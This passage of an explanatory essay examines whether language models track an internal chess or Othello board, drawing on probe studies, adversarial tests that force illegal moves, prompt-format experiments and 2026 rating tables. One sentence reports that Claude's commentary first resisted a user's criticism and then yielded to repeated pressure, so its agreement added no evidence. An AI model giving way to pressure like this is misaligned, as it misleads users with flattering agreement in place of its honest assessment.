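Vafa and colleagues raise a different doubt by testing whether a network treats two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same position. A network with a coherent world model should, because the same moves are legal after both. They trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan, written as turns such as "east" and "north". Nearly all the predicted turns were possible, and probes could identify the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time. But the networks trained on shortest routes nearly always failed to treat two routes to the same intersection alike. The map the researchers reconstructed from their best network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

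They also tested the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. On the same-position test, which runs from 0 to 1, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 and the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with a random legal one, 97 percent of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with only 5 percent of the tournament network's.

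The score of 0.00 is a slightly harsh measure of a network that imitates people. Players who reach the same position through different openings may well continue differently, so taking the history into account can help predict human moves. The collapse after a few unusual moves is a more serious failing. It matters here because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct presumably also learned chess from human games, although that model mostly passed a similar test in Acher's games with random openings.

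In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what a trained network carries over to a new task. They trained one network to predict the orbits of planets, and it did so well. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of gravitational force, but the law of gravity implied by its answers bore no resemblance to Newton's. In Othello, they found that networks generalised according to the set of legal next moves rather than the full board. Such a network would then treat two boards with the same legal moves much alike when learning a new task. This is compatible with the probe results, because a probe can find a complete board even if the network relies mostly on the part that determines which moves are legal.

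In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and tested them against an opponent that always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against networks trained on random games, the opponent forced an illegal move at least 97 percent of the time. A network trained in the usual way on 16 million Lichess games made an illegal move in nearly 40 percent of games, and in 86 percent when the games began with 60 random moves. Every network made errors, although the ones with the most training data made legal moves more than 99.7 percent of the time in ordinary games.

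Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of their networks, the board found by a probe plays no causal role in the prediction. In one of their attacks on the Lichess network, only 19 percent of the illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board. In the other cases, that board was accurate enough to show that the move was illegal, but the network made it anyway.

That seems to contradict Karvonen, but Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. When Karvonen edited only the fifth layer of his smaller, eight-layer network, 85.5 percent of its moves were legal on the changed board. Editing only the last layer made 42.5 percent legal, barely more than the 41 percent with no edit. A board record in the last layer may be left over from computation in earlier layers, so Balogh and Jelasity's finding does not show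 that the middle layers do not use the board. Their attacks still succeeded, which shows that a network can use a board and still not follow the rules reliably.

The newest work on Othello-GPT studies how the network represents the rules rather than the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and moving out of turn. They found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game to about 7 percent. Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01 percent is compatible with this because they counted only the network's most likely move. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether editing the signals their probes detect changes the network's play.

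### The step to OpenAI's model

None of these experiments involved gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because its parameters are private. Giraud's argument therefore reaches this model only by analogy with much smaller ones.

The analogy is fairly strong because Karvonen's network, like OpenAI's model, learned chess by predicting what comes next in PGN records of human games. It came to track the board despite having far fewer parameters and playing less well. But it was trained only on chess, whereas chess was a small part of the OpenAI model's training text. Results from the small networks therefore don't establish whether a model trained on such varied text would also develop a representation of the board, or how complete it would be.

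In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test on seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' learned features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. The features were also very similar across models, so the original result was not peculiar to one small network. But they trained the models on Othello moves for this test, which leaves open what a model learns about a game from general text.

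Researchers can at least ask a closed model for the position. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) mentions a benchmark that asks language models to write out the final board from a list of chess moves. A correct answer would be some evidence that the model tracks the board, but a wrong one would prove little, because a model could use a record of the board to choose moves without being able to write it out.

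A better test would probe a language model that has public parameters and learned chess from ordinary text. In 2022, Li and colleagues proposed a similar test, which was to look for a representation of the board in language models whose training data happened to include game transcripts. A positive result would make the analogy much stronger.

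## Why later chat models played worse, and how models play now

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. According to a forum post about it, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest difficulty, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, by then more than a year old, played well. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) argued that the failures were unsurprising because a language model has "no concept of board state", and that the one success was the mystery.

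The bad play of newer and larger models is awkward for Giraud's argument. If good play is a sign that a model represents the board, bad play looks like a sign that it doesn't. Whether that is right depends on why these models played badly.

Dynomight proposed four explanations. Large models might learn to play chess in their original training, then lose the ability when developers train them to follow instructions. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have seen more chess games than the other models. Its architecture might differ in a way that matters. Different kinds of training data might also compete. Readers soon suggested a fifth, less flattering explanation.

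### The suspicion of a hidden engine

In the Hacker News thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, swiftcoder suggested that OpenAI had treated chess as a benchmark worth winning, built a special case for it into gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and left it out of later models because it brought no lasting press coverage. Another commenter, scott_w, suspected that the model recognises a chess game and passes it to a chess engine. If that were true, the model's play would not support the claim that it represents the world, because the engine would be keeping track of the board.

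OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, so nobody outside the company can completely rule out that a chess engine chooses the moves. Carlini played a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online, and the model still played remarkably well. This doesn't rule out an engine, because an engine would also play well in those positions.

The model's mistakes are better evidence that it wasn't using a chess engine. An ordinary engine would not copy the Bongcloud or do worse on a puzzle because of the moves that led to it. It also would not write "1-0" in place of a move, as the model did in Acher's games. OpenAI would have needed an engine that imitates people, including their bad moves, and sometimes writes something other than a move. A program that continues text is a much simpler explanation. Karvonen's small network also learned to play decent chess without an engine.

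A milder version of the suspicion is more plausible. In the same thread, vimbtw pointed to a public code change that added chess to a set of evaluations. A company that tests its models on chess may also make sure their training data includes chess games. That would be special treatment too, but it would affect what the model learned, not what computes its moves.

### What OpenAI trained on

OpenAI did select chess games for at least one model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from the company dated December 2023, says in an appendix quoted by Willison that GPT-4's original training data included games in PGN, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thought this explained why no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess. Dynomight's results fit that explanation. In other model families, the versions without chat training had a much smaller advantage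 over the chat versions, so chat training may have had little chess ability to spoil.

The passage is about GPT-4, so applying it to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a guess, though a reasonable one because the same company developed both models at about the same time. Such a filter might also help explain why the model predicted too few blunders by weak players in Iglesias's tests, since its training data would have included few of their games.

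The model's chess is less mysterious given that its training data included selected games, since it probably did not learn the game from random internet text. But this does not weaken the argument that it has an internal board, because the games were still only lists of moves, and Karvonen's network developed its record of the board from such lists alone.

GPT-4 had learned from those games, yet as a chat model it played much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in Acher's tests, so the training data cannot explain its weaker play.

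### What the chat format hides

A week after the first post, Dynomight published a partial answer, which Willison summarised. Something about presenting the game as a message to answer, instead of a record to continue, makes the models play much worse.

Dynomight tested the idea on GPT-4o, a chat model, by changing its prompts. Two changes helped most. Including three examples of a game so far, each with a valid next move, gave "a huge boost in performance". Dynomight also had the model repeat the whole game before adding its move, and called this regurgitation. With the right prompts, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

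Repeating the game probably works because it gives the model a familiar task. Once it has written "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.", it is continuing a game record, much as a completion model would. The repetition adds no information about the game, so it can only help if the network can already get from a list of moves to a good move. Further training had therefore not destroyed GPT-4o's ability to play chess, but the usual prompt had failed to bring it out. This illustrates Giraud's point that it is very hard to establish that a model *cannot* do something.

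Dynomight also found that giving the models a list of the legal moves made them play worse. This is odd if their main problem was losing track of the board, since the list supplies what they would be missing.

The format can't be the whole explanation either. text-davinci-003, also a completion model, could hardly finish a game in Acher's tests, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well despite being tuned to follow instructions. Most likely, to play well a model needs both enough chess in its training data and a prompt that looks like the games it learned from.

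### A board to read instead of a game to continue

Most later tests do not ask a model to continue a game. They show it a position, often in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, which describes the board row by row from Black's side. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, the board part of the code is

```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R
```

Lowercase letters are Black's pieces, capital letters are White's, and digits count empty squares. In "5N2", the white knight comes after five empty squares, so it is on f3.

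A model given a position in FEN does not need to remember the game, but it does need to decode a row of letters and digits. A model could track the board accurately while processing PGN, which it has seen in great quantity, and still misread FEN, so failure with FEN is weak evidence about how well it tracks a normal game. Success with FEN is equally weak evidence that it could have worked out the position from the moves. Tests of single positions have the same limit. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* tests whether a model can find the best move in each of 100 newly generated positions, which is a good way to rule out memorised answers but does not show whether the model can follow a game.

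*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave the model no record of earlier moves. At each turn, the model could ask for a picture of the board in text characters, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it went ten exchanges without moving, or failed three times in one exchange to give a valid action. The first opponent was a program that moves at random.

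They tested over 50 models, and most could not reliably beat it. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate working before they answer, did much better than the others. Among the 44 models that scored at all, reasoning models won 45.4 percent of their games on average, and the others won 0.7 percent. The others lost 71.9 percent of their games by breaking the test's procedure, compared with 24.4 percent for reasoning models.

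Those defeats are poor evidence about internal boards, because any model could ask for the legal moves. GPT-4o's results differed widely between the two kinds of test. In *LLM CHESS* it drew 90 percent of its games against the random mover, and the games averaged 195 half-moves out of a permitted 200, so it evidently had trouble giving checkmate even to an opponent with no plan. But with Dynomight's prompts, GPT-4o (perhaps a different version) played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had beaten Acher's random mover in nearly every legal game.

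Kolasani and colleagues measured the effect of the format directly. They counted a win as 1 and a draw as ½, and gave the total as a percentage of games played. o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 73.3 percent on its lowest reasoning setting in the standard test, 95 percent when it received the board in FEN, and 96.7 percent when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that it only had to choose a move. Without the option of asking for legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell from 61.7 to 36.7 percent, but o4-mini rose from 73.3 to 86.7. Each figure comes from 30 games, so o4-mini's rise could be chance. Still, scores vary too much with the format for a low score to measure how well a model knows where the pieces are.

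They then rated a few of the better models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The strongest model, o3 on its low setting, scored 758 on the chess.com scale, only slightly above the site's average player.

### Illegal moves in reasoning models

In August 2025 Acher reported in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a simple sequence of four moves had led both versions of OpenAI's new model into an illegal move. He had done the same to several earlier models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1. He called it "a very specific example", though not a good sign. Finding such a sequence shows that the error is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary play. The Spectator found the chess "woeful" at an exhibition tournament between language models the same month, but most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

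*ChessBench* (2026), a benchmark, reports the harshest figures. In July 2026 it rated its best model, Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview, at only 1149. Its coherence score multiplies the share of a model's moves that were legal by the share of its games with no illegal move. The highest score was 0.915, for gpt-5.4. Neither share can be more than 1, so at most 8.5 percent of that model's games contained an illegal move. For gemini-3.1-pro-preview, which scored 0.810, the limit is 19 percent. In another test, giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8 percent to 73 percent.

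These figures are second-hand. They come from a commentary by Anthropic's chatbot Claude, included in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a post on a York University website. The commentary concludes that current models do not maintain an adequate internal model of the board. Claude first resisted jonathan's criticism of language models, then gave way under repeated pressure, so its agreement adds no evidence.

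The numbers do not quite support the conclusion. A model can copy a move from a list of legal moves without representing the position. Claude Opus had such a list and still failed to give a legal move 27 percent of the time, so something other than losing track of the position must have caused those failures, perhaps the required answer format. As the commentary acknowledges, the improvement from 8 to 73 percent could mean that without the list the model did not represent where the pieces were, or that it did but could not work out which moves were legal.

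Another public ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts gemini-3.1-pro-preview at 2037 or 2178, depending on how long it reasons, some 900 to 1,000 points above its *ChessBench* rating. Part of that gap may come from the rating scales. According to the notes to *LLM Chess*, the public leaderboard of Kolasani and colleagues' project, ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared. But the percentage of legal moves does not depend on a rating scale, and every version of Claude Opus in the Lichess-based ranking made a legal move on its first attempt at least 85 percent of the time. A figure as low as 8 percent probably reflects how *ChessBench* ran that test more than Claude Opus's ability.

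### The ratings in November 2026

The Lichess-based ranking covers the newest models. Each model receives the position in FEN and as a text diagram, along with the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. After an illegal move it gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The ratings are anchored to engines whose strength on Lichess is known, and to a player that moves at random, whose rating is set at 400. These were some of the entries in mid-November 2026, with the reasoning setting in brackets.

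| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| gpt-6-astra (high) | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| claude-fable-5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sept 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
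| gpt-5.2 (no thinking) | Dec 2025 | 645 | 534 to 757 | 68 | 97.5% |
| gpt-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
| gpt-4o | Nov 2024 | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 83.5% |

The best language models are now clearly stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it by 600 points, which by the Elo formula means an expected score of about 97 percent. Gemini's rating corresponds very roughly to 2130 on FIDE's scale, the level of a strong club player. The lead is based on only 13 games, but even the bottom of Gemini's rating interval is well above the top of the older model's. Gemini models hold the top nine places among language models, so Willison's remark that only OpenAI's models could play chess is out of date.

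Going by release dates, the first model in the ranking to rate above gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was gemini-3-pro-preview in November 2025, more than two years after gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out. Newer models are not always better. gpt-5.5, from April 2026, rates between 378 and 523 at its four reasoning settings, while gpt-5.1 reached 1430 half a year earlier.

The ratings at the bottom partly measure reliability. gpt-4o attempted an illegal move about once every six moves, so it would struggle to finish a game under these rules, and it rates below a program that plays random legal moves. GPT-5 on its medium setting made no illegal moves in 22 games, to the precision the ranking gives, although Acher had needed only four moves to force an error. Without reasoning, 91.2 percent of GPT-5's first attempts were legal.

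Most models that the ranking lists both with and without extended reasoning play better with it. For example, gpt-5.1 rates 1430 on its high setting and 487 with reasoning switched off. But strong play is harder to interpret when a model reasons at length, because it can write down where the pieces stand, list candidate moves and check them one by one. Its text then holds part of the record of the board, so a good result no longer shows that the network could keep that record in its activations alone. Models in the ranking also receive the position at every move, so they don't have to reconstruct it.

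For that reason, Gemini 4 Carbon's games are weaker evidence for Giraud's inference than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's games from 2023, although Gemini 4 Carbon plays better chess. The older model had only the moves and replied without intermediate working. It is still the highest-rated of the ranked models that do not reason first, about 1,000 points above gpt-5.2 with thinking switched off.
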